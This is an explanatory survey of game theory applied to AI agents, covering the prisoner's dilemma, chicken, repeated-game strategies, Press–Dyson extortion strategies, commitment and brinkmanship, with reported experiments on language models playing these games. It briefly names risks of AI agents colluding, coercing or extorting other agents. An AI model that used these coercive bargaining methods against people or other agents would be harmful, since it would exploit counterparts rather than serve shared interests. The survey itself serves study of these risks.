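# Cooperation, defection and threats among AI agents: what game theory, experiments and observation show

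## The games, the players and the kinds of evidence

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out its first general form in 1944, and economists, biologists and military strategists have since used it to model firms, animals and states. Researchers now use it to study AI agents, AI systems that choose actions to reach a goal. Most agents in these studies run on language models. In practice, an agent usually acts for an owner, and when two owners want different things, their agents can bargain, cheat or threaten much as the owners could.

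In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff for every player in every possible outcome. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. For some purposes only the order of the payoffs matters, but their sizes also matter when players have to weigh the probabilities of different outcomes.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American military research centre, had two colleagues play a new game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later gave the game a story, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a modern version of it. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. Both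 serve a moderate sentence if both confess, and a token sentence if both stay silent. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

Researchers commonly give the game these payoffs, where a higher number is better:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

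If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting whatever B does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. A doesn't need to predict B's move or even know B's payoffs to see this. The same is true for B, so if each player follows its own payoffs, both defect and get 1, when they could each have gotten 3 by cooperating.

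Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. A player who switched to cooperation while the other kept defecting would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting. Yet both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. Economists therefore call mutual defection Pareto inefficient, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one player better off and nobody worse off.

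Flood and Dresher thought the game was evidence against treating Nash equilibria as the natural solutions of games, and the two colleagues who played it did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft, replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single round. He had a point, since repetition can make cooperation rational.

Nash equilibrium has a weakness that matters for threats. Suppose the table stays the same, but after both players have moved, B can give up 1 point to reduce A's score by 3. B announces that it will defect, and that it will impose this penalty if A defects too. If A believes this, it expects 0 from cooperating and −2 from defecting (1 point minus the 3-point penalty), so it cooperates. B gets 5 points and never has to impose the penalty. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

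But the threat is empty. If A defected anyway, B would have to give up its 1 point for a punishment that came too late to change A's move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that Nash equilibrium allows such threats because it ignores what would happen at points the players never reach. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every threat and promise would be worth carrying out if the time came, which rules out empty threats.

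We can find one by working backwards from the last move. Imposing the penalty would lower B's own payoff, so B would not do it. A can therefore ignore the threat, and both defect for 1 each. Promises also fail when A moves first, B sees the move and no penalty is available. If A cooperates, B gets 5 by defecting but only 3 by cooperating. A can foresee that B would defect, so A defects.

### Chicken and the security dilemma

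Small changes in the order of the payoffs produce quite different problems. The table shows one player's payoff in three games. The second and third use the same numbers as the prisoner's dilemma, but in a different order.

| Game | Both cooperate | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate against a defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
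| Security dilemma, as a stag hunt | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Swerving is the cooperative move. The two lowest payoffs have changed places, so a crash is now worse than backing down. No move dominates, because each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does. There are two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. With these payoffs each then swerves one time in three, so they crash in four meetings out of nine even though neither has made a mistake.

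Fear drives the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes it as a problem among states with no common ruler, where many of the ways one state makes itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also threatened any country with a coast or colonies. In the most severe form of the problem, each side may attack first because it fears the other will.

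Jervis analysed the dilemma using the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only together but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player has two reasons to defect: to exploit the other player and to avoid being exploited. The stag hunt removes the first reason, because every player prefers mutual cooperation to any other outcome. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

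With the payoffs in the table, a player does better to cooperate as long as the chance that the other will cooperate is above one in three. If the payoff for cooperating against a defector falls from 0 to −10, the player needs to be about 85% sure of the other, even though the payoffs for defecting haven't changed. Jervis had this effect in mind when he argued that the dilemma is driven most strongly by how much a player loses when exploited, since a state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what the other side does.

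Communication alone does not resolve the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two prisoners meet beforehand and promise each other silence. There is no penalty for making or breaking the promise, and a prisoner who believes the other's promise still does better by confessing. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. Cheap talk can be useful in other games, such as the stag hunt. If a hunter plans to catch a rabbit alone, and the others' choices don't affect whether he gets it, he has no reason to mislead them by saying "I will stay at my post."

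A costly signal, by contrast, is an act that is informative because it has a downside that a player with other intentions would not accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Cortez, who landed in Mexico with a small force and burned his ships in full view of the Aztecs. A commander who expected to need a retreat would be unlikely to do this. In this telling, the Aztecs concluded that Cortez did not expect to need one, and they withdrew. Burning the ships also gave his own soldiers a reason to fight, because they could no longer retreat.

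### What it means for a language model to play

A language model takes in text and produces text, so an experimenter makes it a player by describing the game in a prompt. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used the 3, 0, 5 and 1 payoffs above and a very plain prompt. It tells the model that it is interacting with another agent over several rounds. It names the two moves L and R, to avoid the loaded words "cooperate" and "defect", and lists the points for each combination. It also states the goal, a final reward equal to the total points from all rounds, and gives both sides' moves from the previous round. The model must answer with a single letter and no explanation.

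The researchers asked each model for a move 50 times in each of five situations: the opening round, and a round following each of the four possible outcomes of the previous one. They used the share of cooperative answers to estimate the model's probability of cooperating in that situation. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google DeepMind and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. A model's only memory of earlier rounds was what the prompt contained, so in ten-round games the researchers included the accumulated history in each prompt.

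The model can't use the points for anything, and they count as payoffs only because the prompt assigns them. Treating them as payoffs is a large assumption, because in game theory a player's payoffs are supposed to reflect everything the player cares about, including any generosity. If each player in the standard table cared about the other's points as much as its own, mutual cooperation would be worth 6 to each, one-sided defection 5 to each, and mutual defection 2 to each. Each player would then do better by cooperating whatever the other did, so the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. An agent therefore faces a prisoner's dilemma only if it pursues the assigned points, and whether a given model does so has to be tested.

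Adding one sentence to a prompt can change the goal a model appears to pursue. With the plain prompt, four of the five models cooperated in all 50 of their opening moves, and Gemini cooperated in 41. When Pal and colleagues added an instruction to "try to get more points than the other agent", four of the five switched to always defecting. The instruction describes a different game, in which only the margin counts, so the switch is not evidence that the models are inconsistent. It does mean that each result describes how a model behaves with a particular prompt.

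The rules of the game matter as much. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four social dilemmas, games in which individual gain conflicts with the common good. In single-round games, all six models defected every time. The paper's prisoner's dilemma had slightly different payoffs (2 for mutual cooperation, 3 for the lone defector) but ranked the outcomes in the same order. The contrast with the friendly opening moves in Pal's repeated game is roughly what theory would predict, though the two studies also used different models and wording.

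### Agents with different owners

For most of the history of AI, people hardly asked how one company's system would treat another's, except in research and a few specialised markets. That has changed because people have begun to delegate their dealings with each other to AI. AI agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). The supplier's negotiator may still be a person, but the supplier could delegate too. In *Agents*, Choudary (2026) describes new assistants that search and compare offers for a shopper and will eventually buy, and expects them to deal directly with sellers' agents.

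Testing has not kept up. Tewolde and colleagues searched the hundreds of benchmarks that popular model leaderboards tracked in April 2026 and could identify only two that involved several agents.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what could go wrong. The report comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems. It sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, like two cars that yield to an ambulance in incompatible ways. Agents whose goals partly differ can fall into conflict. Agents that ought to compete, such as sellers in a market, can collude.

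Conflict here means any Pareto-inefficient outcome in a setting where interests are partly shared and partly opposed. War and overfishing both qualify. In one of the report's more everyday examples, an assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Each user gains a little, but if everyone does it, nobody can get a table.

In the standard payoff table, only mutual defection meets the definition. The outcome in which one player gets 5 and the other gets 0 does not count, because any change would leave the exploiter with less. Similarly, when a threat works without a fight, the outcome can be efficient and so not count as conflict. Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion as instances of conflict, so their concern is wider than their definition. A low rate of "conflict" among agents need not mean that they treat one another well.

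Two of the report's arguments explain why better AI would not by itself solve the problem. First, an agent that serves its owner faithfully takes on the owner's conflicts, so aligning each agent with its own user is not enough to prevent conflict between users. Second, more capable agents should coordinate better when they share a goal, but when their goals conflict, the obstacle is their incentives, and acting on those more skilfully may make the outcome worse. However, according to the report, AI systems could also help by searching a larger space of compromises than human negotiators do, monitoring agreements or acting as mediators.

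### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show what players would do if they pursued given payoffs competently, but not whether a language model is such a player. Small games like Pal's test that directly and let researchers change one number or one sentence at a time, though the stakes are hypothetical. In simulated crises, agents run invented states and have many possible moves. This setting is richer, but there is often no agreed payoff table for judging a move. Studies of evolving populations and of training track which behaviour spreads when success is imitated or rewarded, and their results depend on how the researchers defined success. Observation of agents in use involves real money and real opponents, as with the pricing algorithms, which were not language models, that spread among German petrol stations from 2017. In such cases it is hard to work out what the agents were pursuing and what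 prices would have been without them.

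## Theory of repeated games: when cooperation holds

A player who defects in a single prisoner's dilemma faces no later consequences. If the same two players may meet again, each can base its next move on the other's last one, so a defection that gains 2 points now may lose the player more than 2 points later. Whether it does depends on the continuation probability, δ (delta), which is the chance after each round that another one follows. A game with δ = 0.5 lasts two rounds on average, and a game with δ = 0.9 lasts ten.

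### How much future cooperation needs

Grim trigger is the harshest of the well-known cooperative strategies. A player using it cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for ever. Suppose B uses grim trigger. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, A can expect these totals:

- from always cooperating, 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- from always defecting, 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

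The third round counts for δ² because the game has to continue twice to reach it. Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which gives

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Player A gains 2 points in the round when it first defects and loses 2 in every later round, so it should cooperate if it expects at least one more round on average. When both players use grim trigger and δ is 0.5 or more, neither gains by changing strategy, and they cooperate for as long as the game lasts. The threat is credible because once each player expects the other to defect forever, defecting is the best reply.

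Tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Someone who always defects against it gets 5 once and 1 from then on, as against grim trigger, so δ of 0.5 is again enough to deter constant defection. But tit-for-tat resumes cooperating after a single cooperative move, and an opponent can exploit this by alternating between defection and cooperation. This earns the opponent 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is at least as much only if 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. Sustaining cooperation with tit-for-tat therefore requires an expected game length of at least three rounds, compared with two for grim trigger.

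The retaliation in tit-for-tat also has a credibility problem. Suppose A defects once and then returns to tit-for-tat. If B retaliates and also keeps to tit-for-tat, the two take turns defecting, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²) to B. If B cooperates instead, they return to 3 points each per round. B does better by cooperating whenever δ is above 2/3, which is the same range in which tit-for-tat deters a player from alternating between defection and cooperation. A sensible victim therefore wouldn't carry out the punishment in that range. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) note in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* that tit-for-tat is typically not subgame perfect.

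Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the second of which had 63 entries. But its success depended on which strategies it faced. According to Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, a strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a similar entry that has ways out of mutual retaliation won 31%. They also found that the original set of entries was especially favourable to tit-for-tat. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma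 strategies*, compared 195 strategies across thousands of tournaments and found that no single strategy did well in all of them.

### The folk theorem

A high δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Defection in every round is also an equilibrium for any δ, just as mutual defection is in a single round.

The repeated game has many other equilibria. According to the folk theorem, players who are likely enough to meet again can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs in equilibrium, provided each gets more than mutual defection would give. Each player follows a set pattern of moves and defects forever if the other departs from it.

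The pattern can be quite unfair. Suppose B cooperates in every round, while A cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. A then averages 4 points a round and B averages 1.5. B would get only 1 a round from permanent defection, so if δ is about 0.85 or more, B does best by continuing to cooperate. When one agent exploits another for a long time, or two agents are stuck in mutual defection, they may be in a poor equilibrium that neither can improve on alone, so the outcome doesn't show that either is playing badly.

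### When the last round is known

So far the players have never known which round would be the last. Suppose instead that they know there will be exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. In round 99, neither can affect what happens in round 100, so both defect there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so it leads to defection throughout for any known, fixed number of rounds.

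People usually don't play this way. In experiments, both players often cooperate for at least part of the game. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that perfectly selfish players could do the same if one thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that A is a tit-for-tat player, and 1,000 rounds remain. B could cooperate until A first defects, then defect for the rest of the game. If A is a tit-for-tat player, this earns B 2 points more per round than mutual defection would, or 2,000 in total. If A isn't, B loses at most 1 point. A 1% chance of 2,000 points is worth 20 points on average, so B has good reason to try cooperating. A selfish A also has good reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because its first unprovoked defection would reveal that it is selfish, and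 both players would then defect until the game ends.

Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, which depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. With a 1% doubt and the standard payoffs, their formula guarantees that A imitates tit-for-tat as long as more than 602 rounds remain. The guarantee therefore covers most of a game of 10,000 rounds but none of a game of 100. The limit is loose, though. In one example, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although players should defect only in the last one.

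B may know that A is selfish, and A may know that B knows. Cooperation can still last until near the end of the game if B isn't sure that A knows that B knows. A then pretends to be a tit-for-tat player, and B pretends to believe it. This requires that A's selfishness not be common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

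The kind of doubt matters too. Kreps and colleagues found that if B suspects only that A might enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake, this does not help unless A has a similar suspicion about B, and even then cooperation is only one of several equilibria. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation also becomes possible if the number of rounds falls even slightly short of being common knowledge. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model on people and found that it predicted their behaviour well.

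### Mistakes and forgiveness

In real dealings a player may defect by accident. If one of two tit-for-tat players does so, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they keep alternating between payoffs of 5 and 0. Another mistake may restore cooperation or lead to constant defection. Imhof and colleagues calculate that over an infinitely long game, mistakes lower each player's average payoff from 3 to (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, however rare they are.

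One remedy is to forgive some defections. A generous tit-for-tat player always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates after a defection with probability q. If q is too high, the other player can gain by defecting. With the standard payoffs, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 per round. In a game without end, a constant defector averages 1 + 4q against the generous player, which is less than 3 only if q is below 1/2. A player who alternates between cooperating and defecting averages (5 + 3q)/2, which is less than 3 only if q is below 1/3. The generous player can therefore forgive just under one defection in three. Near that limit, an accidental defection leads to about two more on average before cooperation returns.

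Another remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. Suppose two such players are cooperating and A defects by mistake. A gets 5 and defects again, while B gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so they switch back to cooperating after a single round of punishment.

With the standard payoffs, that single round is too weak a punishment. A player who defects on purpose gets 5 and then 1, for a total of 6, and two rounds of cooperation also give 6. Since the game might end before the punishment, defecting gives a higher expected total for every δ below 1. If mutual cooperation were worth 4 points, win-stay, lose-shift would be stable for any δ above 1/3. Studies that use different payoffs can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same strategy.

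### Partners and rivals

All the strategies so far, except the one that waits for two defections, are memory-one strategies. Five numbers describe each completely: the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Pal and colleagues estimated these numbers for five language models.

| Strategy | First round | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the player defected | After both defected | Class at δ = 0.9 |
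|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Partner |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Partner |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | Partner |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Neither |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rival |
| Extortion (example below) | 0 | 11/13 | 1/2 | 7/26 | 0 | Rival |

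Hilbe and colleagues sort strategies by what they achieve against every possible opponent. Two players using the same partner strategy both get the payoff for mutual cooperation, 3 points a round. No opponent can get more than 3 against a partner strategy, and any opponent that gets 3 leaves the partner with 3 as well. A partner may score less than its opponent, but the opponent would have done at least as well by cooperating. A player using a rival strategy never scores less than its opponent.

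A partner strategy is never the first to defect. Because a rival strategy never cooperates first, everyone defects if all players use one. No strategy can be both a partner and a rival unless the game goes on forever and the first round stops mattering, in which case tit-for-tat is both.

A strategy's class also depends on the payoffs and on δ. Generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.3 is a partner strategy in an endless game, but at δ = 0.9 the limit on forgiveness falls to about 0.26, so the strategy no longer qualifies. Anyone classifying a strategy therefore has to specify the payoffs and δ.

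### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that a player can outscore its opponent without causing mutual defection. Some memory-one strategies keep the player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff at a fixed multiple of the opponent's gain, and still make full cooperation the opponent's best reply.

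In their example, player X cooperates with probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0 after the four outcomes, in the order of the table. Hilbe and colleagues give a proof that needs only simple algebra. Let v₁ be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, v₂ the share in which only X cooperates and v₃ the share in which only X defects. Over a long game, X must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back. It switches to defection after 2/13 of the v₁ rounds and half of the v₂ rounds. It switches back after 7/26 of the v₃ rounds, and never after mutual defection. So

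(2/13)v₁ + (1/2)v₂ = (7/26)v₃, or 4v₁ + 13v₂ = 7v₃

Now take each player's average score and subtract the 1 point it would get from mutual defection. This leaves

- for X, 2v₁ − v₂ + 4v₃
- for its opponent Y, 2v₁ + 4v₂ − v₃

Three times Y's gain minus X's gain is 4v₁ + 13v₂ − 7v₃, which equals zero. X's gain is therefore three times Y's, whatever strategy Y plays.

Y can still choose how large both gains are. If Y always defects, both players score 1 point a round. Y does best by always cooperating. Both then cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11 and X defects alone in the other 4, so X averages about 3.73 and Y about 1.91. X gets more than it would from mutual cooperation, and Y gets less. X can demand only so much, because as the multiple grows, X's best score approaches 4.33 while Y's approaches 1, and Y loses its reason to cooperate.

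A longer memory doesn't help Y. Press and Dyson prove that against a memory-one player, any strategy with a longer memory gives the same scores as some memory-one strategy would. Refusing to cooperate may help if X is watching and might lower its demand. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. If X has fixed its strategy and stopped watching, refusing only lowers Y's score. Extortion therefore works best when Y can see that X can't or won't adapt.

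People often refuse to give in to extortion. In experiments that Hilbe and colleagues review, a program playing an extortion strategy outscored every human opponent it met, but a generous program earned more on average because people cooperated with it more. When participants learned that their opponent was a computer program, they cooperated equally with both programs. In another experiment, modelled on climate negotiations, people who weren't extortionate themselves sometimes voted for extortionate representatives, which is relevant to anyone choosing an agent to bargain for them.

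### Why extortion fades in one population and can pay between two

Evolutionary models replace the reasoning player with a population in which successful strategies spread by reproduction or imitation. Extortion does badly in these models because extortioners meet one another more often as they spread. When two meet, each demands three times the other's gain, which is only possible if both gains are zero, so each gets 1 point a round.

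A strategy can win most of its matches in a tournament and still rank near the bottom on points. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 204 strategies play one another. An extortionate strategy designed to gain twice as much as its opponents won 85% of its matches but came 200th, with 1.82 points a round. Tit-for-tat won no matches and came 69th, with 2.64 points a round. The top strategies, which scored about 2.9, exploited weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones.

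Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, studied a related coercive strategy that fixes every opponent's score at 2. It beats win-stay, lose-shift head to head, by about 2.45 to 2. But win-stay, lose-shift players get 3 from one another, while coercive players get only 2 from one another. Under replicator dynamics, where strategies that earn more than average grow as a share of the population, the coercive strategy died out whether it started at 10% of the population or 90%. It could survive if its users recognised one another by a tag and cooperated among themselves, but only until other players learned to copy the tag.

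Population size affects whether extortion lasts, because in a tiny group lowering others' payoffs is nearly as good as raising one's own. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortion lasted only in populations of about ten or fewer. In larger populations, it helped cooperation replace defection. Extortioners do no worse than constant defectors when the two meet, so they can spread by chance through a population of defectors. Once extortioners are common, cooperative strategies outperform them and take over. An opponent's strategy can also make extortion less worthwhile. According to *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024), an extortioner facing certain fixed "unbending" strategies does best by lowering its demand towards a fair share.

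An extortioner never has to play its own kind when the players come from two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. But once its opponents have learned to cooperate unconditionally, it can earn even more by always defecting, which destroys their incentive to cooperate. The population that adapts more slowly avoids this problem. In one simulation by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, slowly evolving hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus when they played against fast-evolving symbionts. A fixed AI agent facing one that keeps learning would be in a similar position to the hosts.

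Cooperation isn't permanently safe within a population either. Where everyone uses tit-for-tat and nobody makes mistakes, unconditional cooperators earn just as much and can spread by chance, and then defectors can exploit them. Players who use win-stay, lose-shift are safer because they exploit unconditional cooperators, which keeps them from spreading (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993, *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*). Diversity may offer broader protection, because in a large population a varied mix of reciprocators slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations of 1,000 in which 1% of players tried a random new strategy at each step. These populations reached the maximum payoff in every version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma he tested, while populations of 100 with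 far fewer new strategies often stayed at low payoffs. Nowak still describes cooperation as never fully stable.

### What the theory takes for granted

The prospect of later punishment deters only a player that cares about later rounds. An AI agent might not, because its owner set it up for a single deal or because the model doesn't adjust its strategy to how long the game will last. When Pal and colleagues varied the stated chance of the game ending after each round from 1% to 50%, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B did not change their strategies.

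Players must also recognise each other from one meeting to the next, or they can't retaliate against the one that defected. An owner could help an agent with a bad record avoid retaliation by replacing it with an identical one under a new name.

For cooperation to hold, each player has to see what the other did, at least most of the time. An agent that buys exclusive data from another agent may never find out that the seller also sold it to a competitor.

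Finally, the thresholds for δ assume that the payoffs stay the same from round to round. An owner can change an agent's goals between rounds by rewriting its instructions, without warning a partner that has cooperated with it for months.

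## Theory of threats, signals and brinkmanship

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players deter defection by threatening to stop cooperating, and carrying out that threat is easy because defecting is the best reply to a defector. Threats of a lawsuit, a strike or a war are harder to carry out because these actions also hurt the side that starts them. Chicken is the simplest game with this kind of threat.

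### Solving chicken

Suppose that standing firm against a player who yields is worth 4:

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A stands firm** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B yields with probability p, A expects 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p from yielding and 4p from standing firm. These are equal when p = 1/2. So in the equilibrium where both choose at random, each player yields half the time and averages 2 points, and they crash one time in four.

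Suppose a crash is worth −10 to each player. Standing firm is worth 4p − 10(1 − p) = 14p − 10, which equals 1 + 2p when p = 11/12. Crashes then happen one time in 144, and each player's average rises to about 2.83. A worse crash leaves both players better off on average because it makes them much more cautious.

In this equilibrium, the player with more to lose from a crash yields less often than the other, which is hard to believe of real opponents. This happens because each player's chance of yielding has to leave the other indifferent between yielding and holding firm, so it depends on the other's payoffs. If a crash is worth −10 to A but still 0 to B, B yields 11 times in 12 and A yields only half the time.

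A can do better by committing itself, which means giving up its option to yield. Suppose A locks its steering wheel straight ahead and B sees this. B now gets 1 by yielding and −10 by going straight, so B yields and A gets 4. But if B doesn't see the locked wheel, A gains nothing by locking it, and if both players lock their wheels at the same moment, they are certain to crash.

### Making a threat credible

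A company's threat to sue a supplier over $1,000 is empty if suing would cost $5,000. But the economist Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the company has an incentive to bind itself to suing in advance, since a threat that works never has to be carried out.

In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them, so they will refuse. The seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. This fails if the seller pays the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that negotiating with all of them costs too much.

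Delegation can also commit a bargainer to a position. For example, a board that can't meet again for months may authorize its buying agent to pay at most $16,000. A seller who knows this has no reason to press the agent for more.

A threatener can also stake its reputation. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver, because backing down would weaken its position in later cases. A union that bargains with many employers has a similar advantage over an employer that deals with only one union. Staking a reputation works only if outsiders can see both the original demand and the result, so a side with no reputation at stake may insist on secret talks.

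The target can also defend itself by acting before anyone makes the threat, making itself impossible to reach, or appearing unable to understand threats. Timing is crucial, because a target that ignores a threat after the other side has committed to carrying it out will be punished.

### Threats that leave something to chance

If threats always worked, a huge threat would be at least as good as a small one, because neither would have to be carried out. But threats sometimes fail. The target may misunderstand, be unable to comply or have already bound itself to resist. Schelling's solution is to threaten a risk of disaster instead of certain disaster.

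Suppose a target gets 10 if it resists safely, 4 if it concedes and −90 in a disaster. If resisting leads to disaster with probability r, the target's expected payoff from resisting is 10(1 − r) − 90r = 10 − 100r. This is less than 4 only if r is above 6%, so the target does better by resisting when the risk is smaller.

Suppose the threatener gets 10 if the target concedes, 4 if the target resists safely and −90 in a disaster. If it were sure that a risk of just over 6% would work, it would never expect to run that risk. But let f be the chance that the target resists no matter what. Making the threat is then worth 10(1 − f) + f(4 − 94r), while making no threat is worth 4. The threatener gains only if

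r < 6(1 − f)/(94f)

| Chance that the target resists regardless | Most risk the threatener would accept |
|---|---|
| 6% | 100% |
| 20% | 25.5% |
| 50% | 6.4% |
| 60% | 4.3% |

Threatening certain disaster makes sense only if the chance of failure is below 6%. Above about 52%, no threat is worth making, because any risk large enough to persuade the target is more than the threatener would accept.

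The threatener may also have to run the risk before the target can respond. In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who speeds up and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The car might crash before the hitchhiker can comply. With the payoffs above, a threatener in the driver's position would accept a total risk of at most 6%, even if the target were certain to concede afterwards.

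Schelling defines brinkmanship as the deliberate creation of a risk that the threatener does not fully control. The lack of control is essential because, if the threatener could still decide whether disaster happens, the target would expect it to prevent the disaster. Schelling compares the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper towards a chasm. A person standing on it may slip despite their best efforts and drag down the opponent roped to them.

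*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) models the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a thirteen-day game of chicken. Each day, each side either concedes or holds out. If both hold out, disaster strikes with a probability that rises each day. Winning is worth 1, and conceding to a side that holds out is worth −1. Each side's loss in a disaster is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and the other side doesn't know how large it is.

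A one-day version, in which disaster is certain if both sides hold out, shows the effect of this uncertainty. In equilibrium, a side concedes if its loss in a disaster would be above √10, or about 3.2. Only 10% of possible opponents would rather suffer the disaster than concede, but almost 32% hold out, because some hope the other side will concede. Both sides hold out one time in ten. Disaster can therefore strike two sides that would each have preferred to back down, even if neither reasoned badly.

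The Cuban missile crisis also showed how hard it is to keep a risk within chosen limits. On the day the American blockade began, President Kennedy put the chance of war at 20%. The analyst Daniel Ellsberg and his immediate superiors put it between 0.1% and 1%, because they didn't know how much control the leaders were losing. Dixit and colleagues describe a Soviet submarine crew that considered firing a nuclear torpedo. Firing it required the approval of three officers, and two of them agreed.

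### Why rational sides fight

Even tough opponents have a reason to avoid fighting, because it wastes something they could have shared. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight instead of finding a deal. In his example, two sides must divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives each at least $31.

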